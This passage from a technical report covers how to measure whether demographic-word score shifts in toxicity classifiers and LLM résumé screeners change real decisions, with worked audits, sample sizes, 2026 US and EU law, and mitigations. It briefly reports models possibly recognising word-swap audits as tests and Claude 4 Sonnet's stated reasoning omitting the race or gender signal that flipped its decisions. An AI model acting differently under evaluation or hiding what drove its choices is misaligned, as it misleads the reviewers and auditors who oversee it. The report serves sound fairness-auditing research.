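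One metric can also improve while another barely changes. In simple test sentences with the word "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 in the first version of Perspective to 0.84 in a later one, but the negative average equality gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. In the later version, harmless sentences with "gay" were much less likely to outscore toxic sentences about other people, but they still outscored 97% of other harmless sentences. The new version would therefore have greatly helped a website that flags only high-scoring comments, but made little difference to one that sorts harmless comments by score.

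A bias measurement that doesn't use a cut-off lets people compare scorers before deciding how to use them. However, a good value guarantees little about any particular cut-off. Borkan and colleagues prove that an average equality gap of zero implies equal rates at some cut-off between the extremes, but a site may use a different one.

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, show that two groups can have equal AUCs but unequal approval rates among people who would repay a loan. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants, and those who will not repay have the same range of scores in both groups. Among those who will repay, one group's scores are spread evenly between about 0.6 and 1, while the other's are mostly above 0.8 but occasionally low. The AUCs are equal because the second group's low scores offset its many high ones. But a cautious bank that lends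 only to the highest scorers approves far more of the second group's good customers than of the first's. Vogel and colleagues propose equalising error rates at several points across the range of cut-offs the bank might use. The bank must know that range, but not the exact cut-off.

### Newer measures from 2025 and 2026

A recent alternative measures how many résumés drop off a shortlist when the names on them change. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked résumés with four search models, then changed the name on each résumé in the top five to one signalling another gender or race. On average, 46% fell out of the top five. But changing to another name from the same group removed about as many, and with one model, Mistral's, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73%. Like the label distance in the 2019 name study, this exclusion rate mixes bias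 with random error. A résumé in the top five probably ranks there partly because of random error in its favour, so almost any edit is likely to lower its rank.

Comparing name changes in both directions isolates the bias better. With Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's removed 63% of résumés from the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested the method behind the widely quoted 85% figure for résumé screening. This method checks whether the groups appear equally often among the top results. When they combined the results for several advertisements in the same occupation, the share of failed tests rose from 3.7% to 30.7%. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, which make the same imbalance easier to detect.

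*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* accounts for sample size by counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the gap in selection rates is 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13, the "significant excess" is 3 points. If the interval runs from −2 to 18, the excess is zero. The significant excess measures decisions directly, but a zero can mean either that the gap is small or that the group is too small to tell.

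Other studies find that common bias benchmarks for language models poorly predict how the models behave in use. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that scores on three standard tests of next-word prediction had no significant correlation with bias in longer texts, such as bedtime stories, and identified the least biased model no better than chance. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics across eight models and found that even metrics of the same type often behaved independently. These results fit those of Cyberey and colleagues, but neither study repeated their test against simulated selection.

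Even a good metric can fail to predict unequal outcomes if the audit gives the model a different task from the one it will have in use. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assess requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian claimants averaged 0.05 points more than white claimants. When they ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower. Both effects are tiny, but they run in opposite directions, so no summary of the ratings would have predicted which group ranked lower.

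Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap between white claimants and other racial groups was $36. When the claimants' stories differed too, the average gap was $121. Lukk concludes that obvious word swap tests understate disparities, perhaps because models recognise them as tests. However, some of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap. Random differences between stories could raise that average even if no group consistently received less.

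## How can a designer tell whether a shift matters for a given use?

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that an audit should measure harm in the way the model will be used, which means starting from the decision and working back to the score. For a system with a cut-off, a designer can do this in eight steps:

1. State what happens to a text or person beyond the cut-off, who bears each kind of error, and how large an effect would be acceptable.
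2. Collect real texts from the application.
3. Swap the demographic words and score both versions.
4. Measure the shift among texts that score near the cut-off.
5. Convert the shift into flag rates or selection rates.
6. Count the people affected.
7. Compare the result with the limit set at the start.
8. Repeat the test when the model, the cut-off or the population changes.

### Setting the tolerance first

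Suppose a news site automatically deletes every comment whose score reaches a cut-off. False positives harm people who write harmless comments, and false negatives harm the targets of abuse. The site needs to decide how many extra wrongful deletions it would accept before anyone measures how many there are. Otherwise it can set the limit just above the measured number.

Exam designers must also decide whether a difference matters when a question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. *Screening Test Items for Differential Item Functioning* (Longford, 2014) proposes that they state how much bias is acceptable and how serious it would be to reject a sound question or to keep a biased one. Designers who cannot agree on single values may state a set of plausible ones. If a question passes under all of them, they can keep it without settling the disagreement.

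A limit is easier to set as a number of people or decisions. Few editors could say whether a score shift of 0.007 is tolerable, but they can discuss how many harmless comments the site may delete. In this example, the site accepts at most 500 extra wrongful deletions per 200,000 harmless comments about any group, an increase of 0.25 percentage points.

### Collecting and swapping the texts

The test texts should come from the site's own pages and include comments that the system left up. Moderators then label them as harmless or abusive without seeing the scores. Invented sentences can reveal a shift, but the tester needs real comments to learn how many score near the cut-off. The tester should use several words or names for each group, so that one unusual name does not determine the result, and should also make trivial edits to see how much scores move when the group stays the same.

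An employer that has too few résumés to test, or does not want to use real ones, can generate them from its own job adverts using the method of Castleman and colleagues. A language model lists the required qualifications and writes a résumé that meets exactly those. Reworded copies with different demographic signals then form equally qualified pairs. Because the employer can generate new pairs for every test, the screening model cannot have seen them in training. The pairs still need checking by hand. The researchers read 80 of theirs and removed four with minor errors. Generated résumés also cannot show how real applicants' scores are spread, so the employer has to get that from its own records.

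The shift near the cut-off can differ from the average shift. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* found that Danish patients scored 0.721 points lower on average than equally anxious Dutch patients, and classed this effect as negligible. But at the threshold of moderate anxiety, Dutch patients scored 4, the Dutch cut-off, while equally anxious Danish patients scored about 3. The same cut-off would therefore miss some Danish patients with moderate anxiety.

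Comments chosen because their original versions scored just below the cut-off got those scores partly by chance, so almost any edit will tend to change their scores. Choosing comments by the average score of the two versions avoids most of this because it treats both versions the same way.

### A moderation case worked through

The news site's system flags 2% of harmless comments that mention a reference group. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.15, and the word for another group raises scores by δ = 0.02. The standardised shift is 0.02 / 0.15, or 0.13.

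On a bell curve, 2% of scores lie more than 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. The shift has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for the affected group:

2.05 − 0.13 = 1.92

About 2.7% of scores lie above 1.92 standard deviations, so the flag rate rises by 0.74 percentage points. For every 200,000 harmless comments about the affected group, the site deletes about 5,500 instead of 4,000, and the extra 1,500 deletions are three times its limit.

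If the scores do not follow a bell curve, the site can skip this calculation and count the harmless comments that score less than 0.02 below the cut-off.

The number of people affected can be smaller than the number of comments wrongly deleted, because one person can lose several. Suppose the 200,000 comments come from 40,000 people who write five each, and the errors are independent. The share of people who lose at least one harmless comment rises from 9.6% to 13.0%, or by about 1,300 people. If the system instead repeatedly misjudges the way certain people write, fewer people are affected but each loses more comments.

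The shift also helps the site catch more abuse. Suppose 4,000 abusive comments mention the same group, and the site would catch 70% of them without the shift. If their scores have the same spread, the shift raises that to 74.5%, or about 180 more comments. This outweighs the 1,500 lost comments only if the site considers a missed abusive comment more than eight times as bad as a wrongful deletion. A site that holds that view could lower the cut-off for every group, so that the additional wrongful deletions do not affect only people who write about one of them.

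The result holds only for this cut-off and these comments. If the site becomes stricter and flags 5% of harmless comments about the reference group, the same shift causes about 3,100 extra deletions per 200,000 comments instead of 1,500. A big news event could have a similar effect by moving more harmless comments close to the cut-off.

In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the cut-offs that best matched the four models' own decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, so an employer that switches models but keeps a cut-off of 60 may get a much stricter or looser screen. For two of the models, even the best cut-off matched the model's decisions only about 80% of the time. The researchers advise testing the model and the decision rule together for each job, perhaps with a small pilot study.

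### How many texts does the test need?

Scoring both versions of the same text makes an average shift easy to detect. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

n ≈ (2.8 × s / δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift with a 5% significance test. If s is 0.05 and δ is 0.02, n is about 50.

Comparing flag rates takes far more data. If the site scores separate samples of comments about each group, with flag rates p₁ and p₂, each sample needs:

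n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a difference between flag rates of 2% and 2.74% takes about 6,600 comments per group. The number is large because each comment gives only a yes or a no, nearly all are no, and the two groups contain different comments, which adds chance variation. Comparing flags on both versions of the same comments removes that variation and reduces the number to about 2,200, if both versions' scores have the same spread.

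| Question | Method | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a shift, if the true value is 0.02? | Average score difference in pairs | 50 |
| Is the shift within ±0.007, if the true value is zero? | Equivalence test on pairs | 440 |
| Does the flag rate rise from 2% to 2.74%? | Both versions of each comment | 2,200 |
| Does the flag rate rise from 2% to 2.74%? | Separate samples | 6,600 per group |

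Fifty pairs are enough to detect the shift but not to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.006 to 0.034, or 400 to 2,800 extra deletions, so the site could not tell whether it had met its limit of 500. With 1,000 pairs, the range would narrow to between about 1,200 and 1,750 extra deletions.

The site would also have to score about 1,500 harmless comments to find 50 within 0.05 of the cut-off, because only about 3.4% of harmless comments in this example score that close. Scoring them with software takes little computation, and moderators then need to label only the comments near the cut-off.

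### Statistical and practical significance

A designer who runs a large enough test will find a statistically significant shift in almost any system. Borsboom (2006) makes this argument about tests of people in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* A test is unbiased only if the difference between groups is exactly zero, which it almost never is, so with enough data practically every question in every test would count as biased against some group. It is more useful to ask whether the bias is large enough to matter for a particular purpose, and statistics alone cannot answer that.

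Suppose the news site tests 10,000 pairs and finds an average shift of 0.002. With s at 0.05, the shift is clearly significant, at four times its standard error. But it would cause only about 130 extra deletions per 200,000 comments, well within the limit. A second site tests 30 pairs and finds a shift of 0.010, which is not significant. Its true shift could still be 0.025, enough to cause almost 1,900 extra deletions if its scores are spread like the first site's.

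An ordinary significance test assumes there is no shift, so a biased system is more likely to pass a small, careless test than a large, careful one. An equivalence test assumes instead that the shift is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the data rule this out. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the shift and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance. A system whose true shift is right at the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

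For the news site, 500 extra deletions mean a flag rate of 2.25% instead of 2%, which takes a score shift of about 0.007. In the test with 10,000 pairs, the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.003, entirely below 0.007, so the system passes. In the test with 30 pairs, the interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.025, which includes 0.007, so that site needs more data to tell whether its system passes.

The tolerance of 0.007 applies only to this combination of cut-off, spread and traffic. Another site cannot copy it, although it could reasonably copy the limit of 500 deletions.

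### What research on biased tests has found

Researchers who study exams and questionnaires have dealt with the same problem for decades. They call it differential item functioning when people from two groups who are equal in what the test measures tend to answer a question differently. In *Examining the Effects of Differential Item (Functioning and Differential) Test Functioning*, Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2004) examined whether such bias changes who gets selected. They proposed one measure that converts the bias into a difference between the groups' average scores, and another that applies the four-fifths rule at a series of cut-off scores. In data on personality tests, professional licensing and college admissions, many questions were biased, but the net effect on potential selection decisions was trivial.

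This is good evidence that statistically significant bias can be harmless, but it does not apply directly to demographic words. A test has many questions, and some may favour one group and some the other, so the biases can cancel in the total. Borsboom describes such a case in a test of mental functioning given to English- and Spanish-speaking patients. Five research teams used different methods and agreed on only nine of the 21 questions, judging four of those nine to be biased. The total score was still almost unbiased, and removing the four questions could have increased the bias. A résumé usually has only one name on it, and the rest of the résumé may not offset that name's effect on the score.

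Borsboom also argues that selecting people requires a stricter standard than research. A researcher comparing two groups can ignore a bias much smaller than the difference they are looking for. Biases may cancel out and leave group averages accurate, but this does not help a patient who is misdiagnosed because of their ethnicity. Since an organisation usually has to select people somehow, Borsboom recommends the available method with the least bias. A designer would therefore need to run the same test on the alternatives, including human reviewers where possible.

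In *When Does Differential Item Functioning Matter for Screening?*, Gonzalez and Pelham (2021) describe a method close to the procedure for scoring systems. They simulate 25,000 people per group with known levels of a condition, generate their answers with and without the measured bias, and compare who reaches the cut-off. Their example is a depression questionnaire in which 12 of the 20 questions showed bias between people who answered by post and by phone.

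| Result at the usual cut-off | Without bias | Post | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 49.3% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
| Depressed people flagged | 93.7% | 96.9% | 87.8% |
| Other people correctly not flagged | 93.8% | 87.6% | 97.4% |

The phone group's flag rate is 0.80 times the postal group's. This is only an illustration, since bias was measured in 139 people per group and some values had to be assumed. Gonzalez and Pelham give no general limit for an acceptable difference, because it depends on what the questionnaire is for.

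The same method sometimes finds little effect. *Are there subgroup differences in the accuracy of 'screening' questions* applied it to questions about mood and anxiety disorders. Several had statistically significant bias, but accounting for it changed the accuracy for women and men by less than one percentage point. Across all the groups tested, the changes ranged from 0.1 to 9.1 points, with the largest for people with a substance use disorder. The study calls the overall impact minimal, which seems fair for most groups but not for people with a substance use disorder, to whom nine extra errors per hundred people could matter a lot.

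Word swap tests have one advantage over this research. A tester who changes only the name on a résumé knows that both versions describe the same qualifications, whereas psychologists have to estimate from people's answers whether two groups are equally anxious or able.

### How large a shift breaches the four-fifths ratio?

Employers often compare selection rates with the ratio of 0.8 in the US four-fifths rule. The smallest shift that takes two equally qualified groups below it depends on how selective the employer is. Let p be the favoured group's selection rate, and let z(p) be the number of standard deviations above the mean that a share p of a bell curve exceeds. The other group's rate is 0.8p when its cut-off is effectively at z(0.8p). The standardised shift at the limit is therefore:

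δ/σ = z(0.8p) − z(p)

At a selection rate of 10%, the limit is 1.405 − 1.282, or about 0.12. The next table gives the limit for other rates and the number of real applicants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap from selection rates alone.

| Favoured group's selection rate | Other group's rate at the limit | Smallest δ/σ that breaches 0.8 | A shift of 0.03 breaches it if σ is below | Applicants needed per group |
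|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 390 |
| 35% | 28% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 690 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 35,000 |

A shift of 3% of the scale can therefore be well within the ratio for one employer and far outside it for another using the same system. GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men, about 0.04 standard deviations, is below every limit in the table. The most selective employers reach the limit with the smallest shifts, but they also need the most applicants to detect them. An employer that hires 1% of applicants may never get 35,000 from each group, so a word swap test is the more practical way to detect a shift.

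### The law in December 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on few applicants. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

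The rule's future is uncertain because the Trump administration opposes disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be illegal without intent to discriminate. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office wants liability only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office also argues that employers should have to meet only a low standard to justify a practice, and that plaintiffs should have to prove that the practice caused the disparity. A word swap test would be useful evidence on causation because only the name differs between the two versions.

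The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

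The disparate-impact provisions would remain law if the guidelines were rescinded, because they are part of the Civil Rights Act. In its 2026 regulatory plan, the EEOC acknowledges that it can issue binding regulations under that part of the Act only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Workers can still sue, but federal enforcement is shrinking. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Supreme Court may change the law itself. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* describes the Court's coming review of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, which could affect employment too.

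Data for calculating impact ratios may also become scarcer. The law firm Seyfarth says the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' reports on their workforce demographics. An employer could still run a word swap test, which doesn't require knowing any real applicant's race or gender.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, and the employer must publish a summary. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the highest share of any group. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but sets no minimum ratio.

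Ties can distort a median rule. Anzenberg and colleagues used a rule similar to New York's but counted applicants who scored exactly the median as passing. With GPT-4o, about 68% of both men and women passed, probably because many tied at the median. Under New York's rule, those applicants would fail, and the ratios between groups' pass rates could be quite different.

Chance also makes some results hard to classify. The lowest racial ratio is 0.809 ± 0.040 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.774 ± 0.071 for GPT-4o, so either could be above or below 0.8.

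The EU's AI Act classes many hiring tools as high-risk. Providers of these tools must examine their data for bias, provide for human oversight and test the system against measures and thresholds they defined in advance. The Act does not specify an impact ratio, so providers have to choose and defend a tolerance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, so providers need to check which dates now apply.

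None of these standards was written for content moderation. The American rules cover employment, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary comment moderation.

### Why passing a legal ratio is not enough

In hiring, as in moderation, whether a ratio looks good can depend on which outcome it counts. A first screen that accepts 90% of one group and 72% of another exactly meets the four-fifths rule, but it rejects the second group almost three times as often as the first.

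A ratio measured at the median can also understate the gap at a more selective employer's cut-off. With a standardised shift of 0.2 and two groups of equal size, the ratio is 0.85 at the median but 0.69 at a cut-off that only the top 10% of the favoured group pass.

Real differences between applicants can cancel out a score shift in the impact ratio. Suppose one group is better qualified by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the system lowers that group's scores by the same amount. The impact ratio is 1.0, but every member of the group loses points because of a name, and some lose an interview. A ratio can also fail because of real differences in experience when the names have no effect, so a designer needs the word swap test to tell the two causes apart.

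Flips that cancel out across a group do not appear in these ratios. An audit under Local Law 144 also leaves out age, although the language models that Bone and colleagues studied consistently favoured younger applicants.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Points added or removed for a name never measure that, whatever the ratio. An employer may still reasonably keep a system with a tiny shift if every available alternative is worse, but it needs to know how many applicants are affected to justify that choice.

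## Which design choices weaken the link between shift and harm?

A designer who finds that a shift matters may be unable to fix the model, particularly if another company runs it, but still decides how to use the scores.

### Moving the cut-off

A shift changes fewer decisions when few scores lie near the cut-off. Suppose a site removes comments that score at least 0.50, where the density of scores is 0.5, and the density falls steadily to 0.1 at 0.65. Moving the cut-off to 0.65 reduces the change in the removal rate caused by a 0.03 shift from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

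In exchange, the site leaves up the 4.5% of comments that score between the two cut-offs, some of which are abusive. A cut-off works best in a gap between the scores of harmless and abusive comments, but many sites won't have such a gap. Simply raising the cut-off affects fewer people but can increase the ratio between the groups' flag rates.

An employer can let the length of the shortlist vary so that it ends at a gap in the scores. If the eighth applicant scores 84 and the ninth 79, a shift of less than 5 points can't change who is on a shortlist of eight. A shortlist of ten might end between two applicants a fraction of a point apart.

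### Sending borderline cases to people

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing which comments moderators read. One sends them the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sends those closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. The benefit follows a simple rule:

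gain in accuracy = share of comments reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model had wrong

If moderators read 5% of comments and the model had 40% of those wrong, correcting them raises accuracy by two percentage points. In these tests, choosing comments the model was uncertain about raised the share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong by over 30 percentage points, but choosing the most toxic comments found more errors when moderators could read a large share of all comments.

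A review band can also reduce the effect of a shift. The news site in the eight-step example made about 1,500 extra wrongful deletions per 200,000 harmless comments about one group, three times its limit. Suppose it sends moderators the comments that score up to 0.075 above the cut-off and automatically deletes only those that score higher. If the moderators approve every harmless comment, the extra deletions fall to about 480, just within the limit. But the moderators would have to read about 3,900 harmless comments about that group, as well as the abusive ones.

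Kivlichan and colleagues also assumed that moderators are always right, but experiments suggest that people often defer to the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for an interview. Two applicants were white, two were equally qualified and from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The table shows how often people chose more white applicants than applicants from the other group for high-status jobs.

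| Recommendations | How often they favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | – | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. The researchers had based the moderate level on the top 10% of résumés as ranked by three real search models, and a small score shift can produce a large imbalance at the top of a ranking. Participants saw only the recommendations, so they could not tell how small the underlying score differences were.

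These participants came from an online panel and had four minutes per decision. Professional recruiters may be more independent of the recommendation. The applicants were also equally good, so nothing in the résumés contradicted the recommendation, but that is typical of the borderline cases a review band sends to people. Taking a race version of the Implicit Association Test first made people up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though no single comparison was statistically significant.

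People also defer to software when it is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Of those who saw its suggestions, 77% adopted correct ones and 61% adopted wrong ones. If the news site's moderators wrongly deleted 61% of the harmless comments they read, its extra deletions would rise from 480 to about 1,100. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern, which is a reason to hide the score until the moderator has decided.

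Encouraging reviewers to overrule the software more often is not enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the advice was right 75% of the time, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Random overrides would have rejected good advice three times as often as bad advice, so the participants may have done only a little better than chance. Overrides should help more often near a cut-off, where the software makes more mistakes.

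Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could look at a list of recommended candidates before running their own searches. Their searches produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and combining the two produced the fairest lists. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies where they did may have differed in other ways from those where they didn't. The recruiters also searched a large database instead of approving or rejecting borderline candidates, and the site hid names, photos and gender from them.

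*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who use a risk score to screen child-welfare referrals. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, more of the cases they selected received services after the score was introduced, and staff who could overrule the score did better than people or software alone.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) report preliminary evidence that a high AI score helps male candidates more than female ones. Wilson and Caliskan argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that requiring a human in the loop does not solve the problem of reviewers deferring to AI.

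A review band also misses confident errors, such as a score of 0.95 for a harmless comment that contains a reclaimed slur. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that setting aside uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups and even lower accuracy for the groups that already had the most errors. A site can check for this by also sending moderators a random sample of confident decisions.

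### Averaging over swapped versions

When a designer can't retrain a model, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest scoring several versions of each text with different names and using the average. Their toxicity model gave these scores to "I hate" followed by a singer's name:

| Name in the sentence | Original score | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Katy Perry | 0.80 | 0.78 |
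| Taylor Swift | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Rihanna | 0.69 | 0.78 |

At a cut-off of 0.75, using the original scores removes the first two comments and leaves the other two. Using the average gives every version the same score, so every version gets the same decision. All four are removed at a cut-off of 0.75, and all four would stay at 0.80.

Averaging scores across demographic words makes them equal, but the shared score can still be wrong. An older toxicity model rated "Some people are gay" at 0.98. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". The average is 0.36. If a site removes anything above 0.50, averaging keeps the sentence about gay people up. If the cut-off is 0.30, the site would remove all five harmless sentences instead of two.

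Averaging the scores of five versions of every text takes five times as much computation and corrects only for words on the designer's list. It also gives inaccurate scores when the word matters to the meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so averaging their scores rates the insult as too mild. Averaging therefore suits ordinary first names better than identity words. It may also change the spread of scores, so the designer has to choose the cut-off again.

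### Ordering near-ties at random

A ranking system can treat close scores as ties and put the tied items in random order. If an employer interviews three of the six job seekers from the exposure example at random, their expected average relevance is 0.775, compared with 0.79 for the top three. If the women's lower scores are entirely due to a shift, choosing at random does not reduce the expected relevance at all.

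Singh and Joachims offer a more exact method. Their program calculates how likely each person should be to appear at each position, so that the results are as useful as possible while satisfying a fairness rule. The site then draws one complete ranking at random for each search. A mixture of only two rankings is enough to give the two groups of job seekers equal exposure. They recommend tying the draw to the searcher's identity so that anyone who repeats a search sees the same list.

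Shuffling items with similar scores helps less in a long list. Suppose 1,000 items have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the site shuffles them within bands 0.10 wide. Lowering one item's score by 0.03 leaves it in the same band 70% of the time and drops it a whole band, or about 100 places, the other 30%. The average loss is 30 places, the same as without bands. Moving the band edges at random between searches at least prevents the same items from losing places every time.

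The method therefore works best when all the serious candidates fit into one band, for example after an accurate filter has removed the unqualified ones. Wider bands mix in weaker candidates. Diaz and colleagues found this trade-off in search and recommendation systems, where more randomness made exposure more equal but gave relevant items less of it.

### Removing names and changing the instructions

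Removing names stops them from affecting the score, but a résumé contains other clues to an applicant's ethnicity and gender. In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess both from résumés without names. They measured its success with the F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right.

| Details left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
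| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity almost perfectly, while gender became clear gradually from activities, volunteering and hobbies. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would usually reveal less. An employer could hide the languages, but some jobs require particular ones.

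Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably help either. Across the 18 models, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when the models compared résumés, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored them. Some models improved and others got worse, and there was no statistically significant overall pattern.

Instructions not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail when the prompt includes more realistic details. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, which kept the racial gap in interview rates below about 2 percentage points in four open models on a basic résumé test. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.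 Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to their moderation instructions, but it did not reliably close the gap for women either.

Karvonen and Marks found that asking models for reasoning removed the gap in one realistic setting, but the gap returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer who relied on it would have had no warning that the signal had affected the decision.

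### Changing the model

Developers can reduce a shift during training. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared three methods on a toxicity model. Blinding replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the words swapped. Logit pairing penalises the model whenever a swap changes its result:

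training loss = prediction error + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

g(x) is the model's total for text x before it converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, x′ is a swapped version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the average absolute score change in harmless comments.

| Method | Change for words used in training | Change for other identity words | Score for "Some people are gay" | Score for "Some people are straight" |
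|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Adding training examples with swapped identity words helped only a little, while logit pairing nearly eliminated the score differences. Neither method helped much with identity words left out of training. Blinding gave both sentences the same score, but that score was above 0.50, so a site with that cut-off would remove both.

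Overall accuracy, measured by AUC, hardly changed, but the models with smaller gaps missed more abuse. The model trained with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that the identity word affected whether the comment was toxic.

Swapping one word can also produce odd sentences, such as "Jews go to church". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) describes training on examples in which all the related words change together. This reduced flips significantly more than single-word swaps did, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount with both methods.

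Karvonen and Marks edited language models while they were running instead of retraining them. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. They then moved every text to the midpoint along that direction:

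v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

In this formula, v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is how far the text lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The program applies the edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

In realistic hiring tests, this edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, which would remain after names were removed. The edit slightly reduced general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B, the worst-affected model. In tests without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by up to 1.8 percentage points.

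This is good evidence that editing can shrink large gaps, but weaker evidence about small ones. A remaining gap of 2 points would be larger than the 1.4-point loss that GPT-3.5's scores caused for Black men. The tests covered only Black and white applicants, and only men and women. Editing also requires access to the model's activations, which sellers of closed models generally do not provide.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

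The most direct way to correct a measured shift is to use a different cut-off for the affected group. The news site could raise its cut-off by 0.02 for comments that mention the group whose scores are 0.02 too high. This would prevent the 1,500 extra wrongful deletions, but the site would also miss the roughly 180 abusive comments that the shift had helped it catch.

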